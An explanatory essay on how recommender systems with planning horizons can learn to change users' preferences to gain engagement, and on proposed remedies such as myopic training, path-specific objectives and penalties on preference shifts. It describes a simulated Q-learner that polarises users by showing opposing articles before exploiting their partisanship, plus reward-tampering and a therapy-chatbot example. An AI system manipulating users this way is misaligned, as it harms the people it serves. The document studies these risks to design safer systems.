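# Myopic and planning recommender policies, and how they change user preferences

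## How a recommender's planning horizon can affect what users like

A recommender system is software that selects which items from a large catalogue a person sees on a site or app, such as videos on a YouTube homepage, posts in a social feed or products in an online shop. Operators usually train these systems to increase engagement, meaning observable responses such as clicks, watch time or purchases. With enough exposure, the recommended items can also change what people like, and therefore how they engage with later recommendations.

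A policy is the rule the system uses to pick the next items, based on what it has recorded about the user. A myopic (or greedy) policy maximises only the current step's reward. A planning policy maximises total reward over future steps, which depends on the user's state at each of those steps. Most deployed systems are close to myopic. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the basic strategy as predicting how likely a user is to engage with each item and showing the items that score highest. They judge that reinforcement learning, the family of methods that usually produces planning policies, is still largely experimental in this field and not yet widespread in production. Exceptions include YouTube, where Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, ran live experiments with a recommender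 that scored items by long-term engagement, and Facebook, which Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say has begun to integrate reinforcement learning.

### The loop between recommender and user

At each step the system shows the user a set of items, called a slate. The user picks an item or ignores them all, and the system logs the engagement. The interaction also slightly changes the user's preferences, perhaps making them keener on the topic or tired of it, before they see the next slate.

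Researchers use the term user state for everything about a person that governs later behaviour, including preferences and beliefs. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *RECSIM*, a Google platform for simulating recommender users, break the loop into four probabilities:

- the policy, which gives the chance of each slate given the recorded history and the items available;
- the choice model, which gives the chance of each choice given the slate and the user state;
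- the transition model, which gives the chance of each new user state given the old one, the slate and the choice;
- the observation model, which gives the chance of each observable signal given the user state.

A common choice model is the conditional logit. The probability that a user selects an item is the exponential of the item's appeal to that user, divided by the sum of these exponentials over the slate. The sum also includes a "null" item, which represents choosing nothing.

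The user state appears in every line of the list except the one for the policy. The recommender has only the history, which is a poor substitute for that state. A listener who switches off a song may dislike it, or, in an example from the RecSim paper, someone may have rung her doorbell. Kasirzadeh and Evans give a higher-stakes example in which two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their histories are identical, but an article on federal politics will probably interest Alice more. Any model of the loop that leaves out the hidden user state therefore gets cause and effect wrong.

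The system's estimate of a user can also change while the user stays the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, explains how. If a recommender underestimates how much someone likes a category of content, it rarely shows that category and so collects little data that could correct the estimate. A temporary campaign that promotes the category supplies the missing data, the estimate changes, and the feed stays different after the campaign ends. A lasting change in a feed is therefore weak evidence of a preference shift (any change over time in what a user likes) and even weaker evidence of an induced shift (the part of that change that the recommender causes).

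### Discounted reward

The mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions (here, slates), a reward for each step, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. When the decision-maker cannot see the full state, as here, the process is "partially observable". One more number completes it. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. A policy's return from now on is

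r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the current step, r₂ at the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a click ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a click now. With γ = 1 all clicks count alike. With γ = 0 every term after r₁ vanishes and only the current reward remains, which is why Ie and colleagues treat a myopic model as the special case γ = 0 of a planning one.

The same point comes out more sharply in the equation for the value of showing slate A in state s:

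Q(s, A) = R(s, A) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, A) V(s′)

R(s, A) is the engagement expected from the slate now. P(s′ | s, A) is the probability that the slate moves the process to state s′, V(s′) is the expected return from there, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Any effect the slate has on the user's future tastes enters through P, which is in the term multiplied by γ. When γ = 0, that term is zero, so two slates with equal expected immediate engagement get equal value, even if one would leave the user with quite different interests.

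At any higher γ, P matters, whether or not the designer intended it to. A planning system can gain reward by changing users' preferences without having an explicit model of them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that, to collect reward, the system must implicitly learn how preferences change, as it must learn the rest of its environment. The paper adds that each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The sum therefore combines approvals given under different preferences, with no penalty for having changed them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) warns that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, provided the user stayed engaged. It proposes a penalised objective, equal to engagement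 minus a penalty for such shifts.

### Changing users, and having an incentive to change them

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims about a policy: that it changes users, that it has an incentive to influence them, and that it acts on that incentive.

The most modest claim is that a recommender changes what its users like. Carroll and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that any recommender policy will influence preferences to some extent. This includes myopic policies, because their recommendations affect users' tastes, which shape the data the policies receive next.

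Kasirzadeh and Evans, drawing on earlier work on causal diagrams, say that a recommender has an incentive to influence users when it can change them and the change would increase its expected reward. Recommenders can often change users, but whether this increases reward depends on the users and the catalogue. Carroll and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why some preferences yield more engagement than others: the catalogue may hold more content that matches them, and strong tastes may produce more clicks than weak ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, add that a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

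Krueger and colleagues argue that a policy with γ = 0 does not meet the payoff condition, because it counts only the immediate reward and a change in the user affects rewards only from the next step onward. They also warn that setting γ to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour in practice.

A recommender can have an incentive to shift users' preferences without acting on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would come to behave that way at above-chance rates given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if it actually does. A revealed incentive may not be pursued because it is too hard to learn which recommendations will shift a user, or because the learner finds an easier way to get reward. The RecSim paper reports two sources of difficulty in learning this: signals from user behaviour are extremely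 noisy, and some aspects of the user state change so slowly that their effects take months to detect. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their 2022 simulation so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will have this property.

Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a usable test for the last step. It compares the policy that training produced with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two recommend different things in some state, the real policy exploits its influence. The test concerns the reason for a choice, regardless of how much preferences shift as a result.

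Krueger and colleagues note that removing a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences does not prohibit the change, which may still happen incidentally. It also does not create an incentive to keep preferences as they are. They often prefer not to have that second incentive, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument or new evidence.

### A four-step example

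In this invented example, a user clicks on topic A with probability 0.5 and on topic B with probability 0.4. Each showing of A raises its click probability by 0.1. Each showing of B raises its click probability by 0.2, up to 0.9. The recommender has access to all these numbers and shows one topic at each of four steps. The planner weights all clicks equally (γ = 1).

| Step | Myopic policy shows | Chance of a click | Planning policy shows | Chance of a click |
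|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | B | 0.4 |
| 2 | A | 0.6 | B | 0.6 |
| 3 | A | 0.7 | B | 0.8 |
| 4 | A | 0.8 | B | 0.9 |
| Expected clicks | | 2.6 | | 2.7 |

The myopic policy shows A first because A's chance of a click is 0.5 and B's is 0.4. That raises A's chance to 0.6, so the policy shows A again and continues to do so until the end. The planning policy shows B throughout. Compared with the myopic policy, it gets 0.1 fewer expected clicks at the first step, the same number at the second, and more at each later step. Any mixture of the two topics yields fewer expected clicks than showing only A or only B. The best mixture, one showing of A and three of B, yields 2.3.

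Both policies change the user by similar amounts. Four showings of A raise its chance of a click from 0.5 to 0.9, while four showings of B raise its chance from 0.4 to 0.9. An observer who measured only how far tastes had moved would have trouble telling which policy had planned. The test from Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguishes them by considering what each policy would do if showings had no effect on the user. A would then get 2.0 clicks over four steps and B only 1.6, so both policies would show A throughout. The myopic policy starts with A whether or not showings affect the user. The planning policy switches from A to B only because B's appeal will grow, so it is the only one that chooses items in order to change the user.

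The result also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Over two steps, A has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0, and over three the topics tie at 1.8. Over four steps, B has the higher total only if γ exceeds about 0.755, because heavier discounting makes the later gains too small to offset the initial loss. A planner with a short enough horizon therefore behaves like the myopic policy in this example.

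Published models have the same structure, and calculating returns in them does little to settle whether the change in preferences is good. Ie and colleagues first tested their YouTube method on simulated users. Consuming an item changed a user's interest in its topic, usually increasing it if the user already liked the topic. Fourteen of the twenty topics were of low quality. High-quality items used up less of the user's time budget and so prolonged the session. A recommender could therefore give up some early engagement to nudge users towards better topics, a shift few people would object to. The best planning variant earned an average return of 174.6 per session, against 166.3 for the myopic one and 159.2 for random slates, and its users consumed better items on average. High-quality items would have lengthened sessions even if interests had stayed fixed, so these totals mix the benefit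 of shifting tastes with that of serving better content.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives a contrasting toy case. A system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he initially rates at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises summed reward always exposes him. Here too an early loss leads to a larger later gain, but most readers will recoil. Carroll and colleagues observe that the influence can look desirable if the same numbers are given a different story, and conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify the right answer.

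Some researchers argue that designers should avoid planning because it rewards systems for changing people, others that designers should keep it but penalise preference shifts, and others that it serves users better than myopic optimisation does. They disagree about whether myopic training removes the incentive to influence users, how myopic recommenders shift preferences without planning to, what changes when a system plans for an objective that includes the penalty, whether simulated users can be trusted, and what experiments on real people show.

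## The case against planning: it rewards changing the user

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the case against planning in lectures, interviews and his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argues that a system trained to get clicks can do better by changing users than by just learning what they like and showing them more of it. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that social media content-selection algorithms pursuing a long-term objective will learn to manipulate people so that their clicks become more predictable. A recommender can more reliably find something that a predictable user will click. In his 2021 Reith Lecture, quoted in the New Statesman (2021), Russell added that users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable. If so, a recommender could get more clicks by pushing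 people towards extremes.

Russell explained the mechanism more fully in an interview with the World Economic Forum. He said the way to maximise clicks is to send people a chain of content that "turns them into somebody else", someone more susceptible to whatever comes later. He compared this to getting out of a chair to begin a trip to San Francisco, a first step worth taking only because of where it leads. This can happen without anyone intending it. The algorithm has no concept of a person, only a history of clicks, and Russell regards polarisation as a by-product. He expects more capable systems to make matters worse because they would have better models of human psychology.

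A system that maximises clicks gains from making users more predictable only if they also click more often, since a user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable. The recommender that Krueger and colleagues describe is scored on the accuracy of its predictions, so it would gain from predictability of any kind. Russell's argument also works only if the system plans, and most deployed recommenders are close to myopic, so the argument is more convincing as a warning about planning than as an explanation of polarisation that has already happened. Russell told the World Economic Forum that his claim about manipulation rests on mathematical models, and that the evidence from real platforms is suggestive but not conclusive because the companies keep the relevant data to themselves.

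### From recommendation to opinion to reward

Causal influence diagrams make this kind of argument precise. Each diagram is a graph with three types of node: decisions, utilities (the quantities the agent tries to maximise) and everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. Any other arrow means that the first node directly affects the second.

Such a diagram can reveal an instrumental control incentive, which is an incentive to control something as a means to reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the formal definition. An agent has this incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative action a,

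E[U(Xₐ) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where o is what the agent observes and U is its total utility. U(Xₐ) is the utility it would get if X took the value that action a would have given it, while everything else followed from the action actually taken. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a plainer reading: if the agent could choose its effect on X separately from its other effects, would that choice matter?

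The diagram alone is also enough to determine whether an instrumental control incentive over X is possible. It is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. If there is such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the probabilities and rewards.

Kasirzadeh and Evans draw the diagram for a media recommender. A is the recommendation, S is the record of past recommendations and responses, θ is the user's hidden interests and opinions, and R is the reward. Two of the paths from the first recommendation to a reward are:

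- A₁ → S₂ → R₁
- A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

Designers want the upper path, in which the system recommends an article, the user clicks, the record changes and the click earns reward. On the lower path, the recommendation changes the user's opinions, the new opinions (θ₂) affect the response to the next recommendation, and that response earns reward. Because θ₂ lies between a decision and a utility, the diagram allows an incentive to control it. A myopic policy ignores R₂, the earliest reward on the lower path, when it chooses A₁, so the incentive appears only when the system plans.

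Kasirzadeh and Evans call the resulting problem user tampering. Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an incentive to influence the user's opinions. A trained policy *exploits* it if at least one recommendation would have been different if recommendations had not affected the user's opinions during training.

### Why remedies for reward tampering do not transfer

Researchers had already proposed remedies for a similar problem called reward-function tampering, in which an agent interferes with the rule that scores it. The two problems look alike because the user's response decides whether a recommendation earns reward, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that they have different causal structures. In reward-function tampering, the correct scoring rule contains a hidden parameter that the agent's actions cannot change. The agent is rewarded based on its estimate of this parameter, so it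 can raise its reward by corrupting that estimate. A recommender has an explicit, fixed scoring rule that rewards clicks. The hidden quantity is the user's opinions, which determine how the user responds, and recommendations do change those opinions.

This difference rules out three of the proposed remedies, which all assume that the hidden parameter does not affect the next state the agent observes. In a recommender it does, because users' opinions influence their clicks, and clicks are part of the observed state. Removing clicks from the state would make the assumption hold, but the learner could then no longer find out which recommendations work.

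A fourth remedy, which comes closer to working, is to build an explicit model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the engagement that the model predicts instead of the engagement that occurs. The recommender would then get no reward for changing the real user. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change by themselves. If someone develops an interest in politics on her own, a recommender tied to the old model will keep showing her very little of it. To update the model safely, designers would have to know how her preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an open problem.

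### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

To see whether a learner would actually exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. In each episode the system makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each recommendation comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each click earns a reward of 1. The user comes at random from a population of five, with these initial click probabilities:

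| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The learner has no access to these probabilities. Its state is six counts: how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked.

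Users' opinions change through a backlash effect. Showing a left-wing user a right-wing article, whether or not they click on it, multiplies their chance of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react the same way to left-wing articles. Centrists have no opposing side, so their opinions stay fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they capped click probabilities at 0.75 because a user who clicked everything from one side would be unrealistic, but the formula in their appendix has a cap of 1.0.

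The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last recommendation counts for about 97% of a click on the first. The recommender learns by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every combination of state and action and improves the estimates by trial and error. Industrial systems more often use deep Q-learning, where a neural network produces the estimates. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the tabular version because it provably converges to the optimal policy, while a neural network might converge to a harmless policy even if tampering yielded more reward.

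They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users it followed a clear sequence:

- During roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed what sort of user it had.
- During the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked but which made them more partisan.
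- During the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

Right-wing users got the reverse treatment. The centrist got recommendations that closely matched their initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with four users the learner was not trained on, including an "extremely left" user with click probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05.

The middle phase can increase total clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that each opposing article raises the chance of a click on the user's own side by a tenth. Showing the strong-left user one right-wing article reduces expected clicks by 0.3 at that step, because the chance of a click is 0.1 instead of 0.4. It also raises the chance for left-wing articles from 0.40 to 0.44, a gain of 0.04 at each later step, so eight more recommendations make up the loss. If an episode starts with one right-wing article and the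 remaining 29 are left-wing, it yields 12.86 expected clicks, against 12 for left-wing articles throughout. If γ were below about 0.885, the discounted later gains would no longer make up for the initial loss.

### How much the simulation shows

The backlash is an assumption of the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans took it from research on social media users and say they simplified it heavily because they wanted an environment in which tampering could occur. Sparr (2022) builds on their work in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, and also describes the Q-learner as tampering when this mechanism is present. Sparr then trained agents with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, and says the aim was to highlight a possible future use of such systems, without claiming that it is happening now.

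The learner, however, had to discover from click counts alone that showing opposing articles increases clicks later, that the best direction to shift opinions depends on the user, and that centrists do not respond. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a planner can learn to exploit a strong and regular effect on users. It is much weaker evidence of how often real recommenders would do so. The simulated users cannot leave, and only the recommender changes their opinions. On a real platform, the gain from changing someone's opinions could be too noisy to detect, or tiny compared with the gain from matching existing tastes better. Kasirzadeh and Evans call for tests with more sources, more complex users, outside influences on preferences and longer episodes.

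The study's comparisons also don't show how much reward a recommender could get from users whose opinions had stayed the same. One comparison policy recommends at random. The other, modelled loosely on a multi-armed bandit (a simple method for finding the best of several options by trying them), recommends at random for the first ten steps and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. It received cumulative rewards similar to those of the learned policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly converged on tampering although policies that did not exploit it got about the same reward. But ten random recommendations include, on average, more than three from the opposing source, so the bandit-like policy also polarises left- and right-wing users before it starts exploiting their tastes.

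Neither comparison policy is the planner's own Q-learner with γ = 0, which is needed to isolate the effect of planning. The click probabilities suggest roughly how that version would behave. Averaged over the five users, every source starts with a 0.22 chance of a click. If a myopic learner opened with a left-wing article and the user ignored it, right-wing articles would become the best choice, with a chance of about 0.24 even before any backlash. The strong-left user ignores that first article 60% of the time, and would then receive an opposing article and become more partisan. So a myopic learner would probably polarise some users too, but by misjudging their politics, and its objective would not favour continuing once it had identified them. The planner showed most of its opposing content after the profiling phase, when information about the user was less useful. That timing and the different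 treatment of the centrist are the best evidence in the study that the policy exploited its influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from this pattern. Their own definition calls for a comparison policy trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on opinions, and they do not report training one.

### Hiding the incentive

If planning gives a recommender an incentive to change users, the most direct remedy is to train it on immediate reward alone. Krueger and colleagues support this approach by arguing that, in real settings, a system has far too many ways to raise its score for designers to assign each one a suitable reward or penalty. Learning the penalties from human feedback helps, but the system can influence the people giving feedback, and one way to get better feedback is to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

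Krueger and colleagues therefore propose managing incentives as a complement to better rewards. A learner that ignores how its actions affect later users has no incentive to manipulate them, even by methods its designers never thought of. Designers do not have to decide which preferences are good or recognise manipulation when it occurs. This is the main attraction of myopic training over penalties on preference shifts, which Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022. However, Krueger and colleagues found that setting the discount factor γ to zero does not always produce such a learner.

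Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest confining planning to part of the system. A recommender could combine several sub-models, each representing the interests of one group, such as users, content creators or society at large. Every sub-model except the one for users could use reinforcement learning. They present this as a direction for research. It might not remove the incentive to change users' opinions, because a sub-model that planned on behalf of creators could still receive more reward if users' tastes moved towards those creators' work.

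### Removing the reward that flows through preference change

Myopic training excludes every delayed effect of a recommendation, including harmless ones. For example, good recommendations may bring a user back more often, but myopic training doesn't reward the system for that. Farquhar and colleagues propose a more selective remedy, the path-specific objective, which counts later rewards except any part that comes from changing the user's preferences.

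They begin by dividing the state into a robust part and a *delicate* part. A delicate state is one for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate action can easily push in a bad direction. A person's political beliefs are their example: designers might have no defensible ranking of beliefs, and might think it wrong to build one into a product. To evaluate a candidate recommendation, the designer then does the following:

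1. Choose a default recommendation, and assume some policy for the later steps.
2. Estimate how the user's preferences would develop after the default recommendation.
3. Simulate the return from the candidate recommendation, with preferences forced to follow the course from step 2 and the rest of the state free to respond to the candidate.

The system picks the candidate action a with the highest simulated return, U(π, a, Z_ā), where π is the assumed later policy, ā is the default action and Z_ā is the course that the delicate state would take under the default. Since Z_ā does not depend on a, changing preferences cannot raise an action's simulated return.

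For the strong-left user, opening with a right-wing article yields 12.86 expected clicks and opening with a left-wing one yields 12, so an ordinary planner opens with the right-wing article. Under a path-specific objective with preferences held at their current values, each later left-wing article has a 0.40 chance of a click whichever article comes first. Opening with the right-wing article then scores 11.7, while opening with the left-wing one still scores 12. The system still adds up reward over 30 steps, but provoking the user no longer increases the total.

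Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate how preferences would develop undisturbed. They consider it most principled to simulate what would happen under a default policy that designers trust. If that is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how preferences normally develop, or hold preferences at their current values. The last option is equivalent to the frozen preference model, which Kasirzadeh and Evans criticised because it soon goes out of date. Their objection is weaker if the system updates the frozen values before each decision, but that requires it to observe the user's current preferences.

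A toy problem shows the difference between having no incentive to change something and trying to keep it as it is. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long way, because with the person's position held fixed, the short way earns nothing. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. A recommender built this way would adapt to a user who became interested in politics independently, but would have no incentive to create that interest.

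Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a content recommendation simulation designed by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Several neural-network recommenders learn in parallel over 2,000 steps, and every ten steps an outer loop replaces the worst with copies of the best. This selection rewards recommenders whose users have become easier to please. Farquhar's team treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, and calculated the selection scores using estimates of users' undisturbed preferences instead of their actual ones.

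All three ways of estimating those values reduced preference drift compared with ordinary selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. The trusted-policy version, which used random recommendations as its default, did slightly better than the other two. The result is encouraging, but the objective corrected an outer loop around recommenders that learned from immediate predictions. It was not applied to a recommender that planned a sequence of recommendations for each user, as the Q-learner of Kasirzadeh and Evans did.

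Preferences still drifted in every condition, even under random recommendations, because users in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see. More accurate recommenders caused faster drift, since they showed people the same favourite topics repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to change users makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning unintended side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. A recommender with no incentive to change anyone can still do harm, as can a myopically trained one, if the content that a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them.

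The path-specific objective also requires a causal graph of the user and a way to observe beliefs, which recommender designers seldom have. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot supply the required quantity. An early recommendation changes the robust state, which then affects later reward both directly and through the user's preferences. An experiment can vary the recommendation, but it cannot let the change in the robust state affect reward while blocking its effect on preferences. A simulator can, so unless designers make further assumptions, the method works only as well as the simulator models the user.

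Designers must also decide which parts of the user are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. Their experiment treated loyalty as something the system may try to influence, assuming that a service may try to earn repeat visits by being good. Someone worried about compulsive use would class loyalty as delicate too, and remove the reward for changing it. Each addition leaves less for the system to plan for. If designers classed the whole state as delicate, later rewards would be the same for every candidate, and the policy would choose by immediate reward alone, as it would with γ = 0.

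## The case for planning with a penalty on preference shifts

Myopic training and path-specific objectives both aim to stop a recommender from earning reward by changing its users. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues reply that this is not enough, because a system with no such reward can still shift users in systematically undesirable ways. Russell, who warns that planning systems learn to manipulate people, is one of the paper's four authors. They argue that anyone who chooses a recommender is also choosing how its users will change, and propose that designers do three things before a new policy goes live:

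1. Estimate how users' preferences would develop under the policy, using a user simulator learned from past interactions.
2. Judge whether those shifts look undesirable.
3. If they do, train the policy to avoid them.

Designers can train on the resulting penalised objective either myopically or with planning. The argument for planning is that a preference shift usually builds up over many slates. A planning policy can avoid a slate that would lead to later penalties, while a myopic policy does not account for them.

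### Safe shifts and the two baselines

There is no agreed definition of a bad preference shift. Carroll and colleagues therefore name a few shifts that they are prepared to trust, called safe shifts, and measure how far a policy takes users away from them. The list is deliberately incomplete, so a large distance does not prove that a policy harms anyone, but it gives designers a reason to investigate.

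In the first baseline, the user keeps the preferences they had before the first recommendation. Carroll and colleagues call this "very crude" because people change their minds all the time.

The second baseline is the natural shift. Ideally, this would be how someone's preferences would develop if they had access to all content, could process it, and had full control over how their own tastes changed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a user who receives random slates. Random slates serve no goal and don't give the user a skewed idea of the catalogue. At step 20, a user's natural-shift preferences are those the same person would have had after 19 random slates. Designers can never observe these preferences, so they have to estimate them with the simulator.

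### Measuring the distance

Carroll and colleagues represent items and preferences as lists of numbers, one per feature. They calculate an item's engagement value by multiplying each of its features by the user's preference for that feature and adding up the results.

Write eₜ(u) for the engagement value of the item that the user picks at step t, as judged by preferences u. The user's actual preferences at that step are uₜ, and the safe ones are vₜ. The distance is then

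D(v) = Σ E[eₜ(uₜ) − eₜ(vₜ)]

where the sum runs over all steps and E is the average over everything random. The items stay the same in both terms, and only the preferences that judge them differ. Suppose a recommender has turned someone into a golf fan, who now gets 0.9 from a golf video. If the same person would have got 0.3 from that video after a series of random slates, the step adds 0.6 to the distance.

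This measure registers a shift only if it affects engagement with the items the user picks. If the golf fan has also lost interest in opera because the system stopped showing it, the distance doesn't change. The measure is also not strictly a distance, because it is negative when people have tired of items they would still have enjoyed under the safe preferences. Carroll and colleagues say that designers could easily substitute another measure.

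### From a penalty to a weighted average

The penalised objective is total engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Let u₀ be the initial preferences, nₜ the natural-shift preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ the weights on the two penalties:

J = Σ E[eₜ(uₜ)] − ν₁D(u₀) − ν₂D(n)

Substituting the definition of the distance gives

J = Σ E[eₜ(uₜ) − ν₁(eₜ(uₜ) − eₜ(u₀)) − ν₂(eₜ(uₜ) − eₜ(nₜ))]

and collecting the terms in eₜ(uₜ) gives

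J = Σ E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)eₜ(uₜ) + ν₁eₜ(u₀) + ν₂eₜ(nₜ)]

If the two weights are positive and sum to less than 1, the penalised objective is a weighted average of three ratings of the same items: the user's current rating, the rating they would have given at the start, and the rating they would give now if they had been shown random slates. If the weights summed to more than 1, current engagement would have a negative weight, and the policy could score higher by making users enjoy its items less.

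Carroll and colleagues give an equivalent form, in which current engagement has a weight of 1 and the other two terms have adjustable weights. Dividing the last line by (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) produces this form, and the best policy stays the same because the divisor is positive. In their experiments, they weight the three terms equally, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3.

The paper's pseudocode for training, Algorithm 3, has a plus sign in front of the distance where this derivation needs a minus. A plus sign would reward the policy for shifting users' preferences. It is almost certainly a misprint, because the objective in the main text gives positive weight to engagement under the baseline preferences, which only a minus sign can produce.

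The invented user from the four-step example shows the effect of the penalty. This user is more likely to click on topic A at first but comes to like topic B faster. Suppose the natural shift is the one that occurs under a random recommender, which picks A or B with equal probability at each step.

| Expected clicks over four steps, judged by | A throughout | B throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 2.60 | 2.70 |
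| Initial preferences | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Natural-shift preferences | 2.30 | 2.19 |
| Equal-weight average | 2.30 | 2.16 |

With equal weights on the three terms, the planner switches from B to A and so behaves like the myopic policy. A scores higher than B once each penalty weight exceeds about 0.14. The user's preferences still change, but the planner no longer gives up early clicks to build a taste for B.

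Whether that is an improvement depends on the topics. If A is celebrity gossip and B is learning the guitar, the penalty has steered the user away from a topic they might later have been glad to discover.

### Objections to the baselines

Used alone, the initial-preference baseline would keep the user's preferences fixed. Carroll and colleagues concede that they do not want a system that actively tries to do this, so they combine the baseline with the other terms. With equal weights, the recommender can still earn reward for serving a genuine new interest through current engagement, and through the natural-shift term if the interest would have developed anyway. But the weight on initial preferences never declines, so after five years a third of the score would still depend on what the user liked on the first day.

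Updating the baseline does not fully solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a system can keep someone in a particular state of mind, and that this person, when asked again, may say they prefer to stay there. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of its user, Charlie, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

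The natural-shift baseline has a different weakness: showing people random slates is different from giving them no recommender. If a catalogue has nine gossip videos for every documentary, a random feed is mostly gossip, and the "natural" shift includes the effect of that catalogue. Without a recommender, people would also search, subscribe and take suggestions from friends. Carroll and colleagues present random slates only as an approximation that removes the policy's own choices. A better substitute is hard to find. In one of their 2024 examples, they count serving ordinary news as doing nothing, because a feed ranked by upvotes, such as Reddit's, would probably do that by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

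They reply that the idea of inaction is still useful for theoretical analysis, and that designers should be especially cautious in settings where it is hard to define. That is reasonable for theory, but a training penalty needs an actual baseline, and if the baseline is wrong, the policy will learn to avoid the wrong preference shifts.

Critics can also object that the penalty discourages welcome growth. Carroll and colleagues (2022) accept that their method will penalise some safe policies, and defend this as a cautious choice. The drawback of this caution varies by product. A news feed may lose little by staying close to the natural shift. An educational assistant is meant to change people, and a baseline of random lessons would penalise it for teaching well.

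The most serious objection is that engagement is not welfare. All three terms of the objective measure engagement, and they differ only in which preferences they use to evaluate it. If someone arrives with a compulsive habit, the initial-preference term rewards the system for feeding it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that what they call preferences is a hidden variable that explains behaviour in the moment and does not lend itself to capturing long-term preferences. They defend the sum of the three terms only as a better proxy for true value than any single term.

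A clickbait example in the 2024 paper suggests that adding the baselines can make the proxy worse. Clickbait gives more immediate reward than news, but it disillusions the user, who then gets less from later recommendations. A planner scored by actual engagement serves news until the last step, then serves clickbait because there is no later reward to lose. A planner scored by initial preferences or natural-shift preferences serves clickbait throughout. Both scores use the preferences of a user who never became disillusioned, so they don't count the damage. Two of the three terms in the penalised objective would therefore favour clickbait here, and the term for actual engagement would have to outweigh them.

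### Whose preferences should judge a change?

Choosing a baseline means choosing which version of a person rates the system's behaviour. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues study this choice using a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which adds a set of cognitive states to the ordinary process. A cognitive state includes anything about the person that affects how they rate an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

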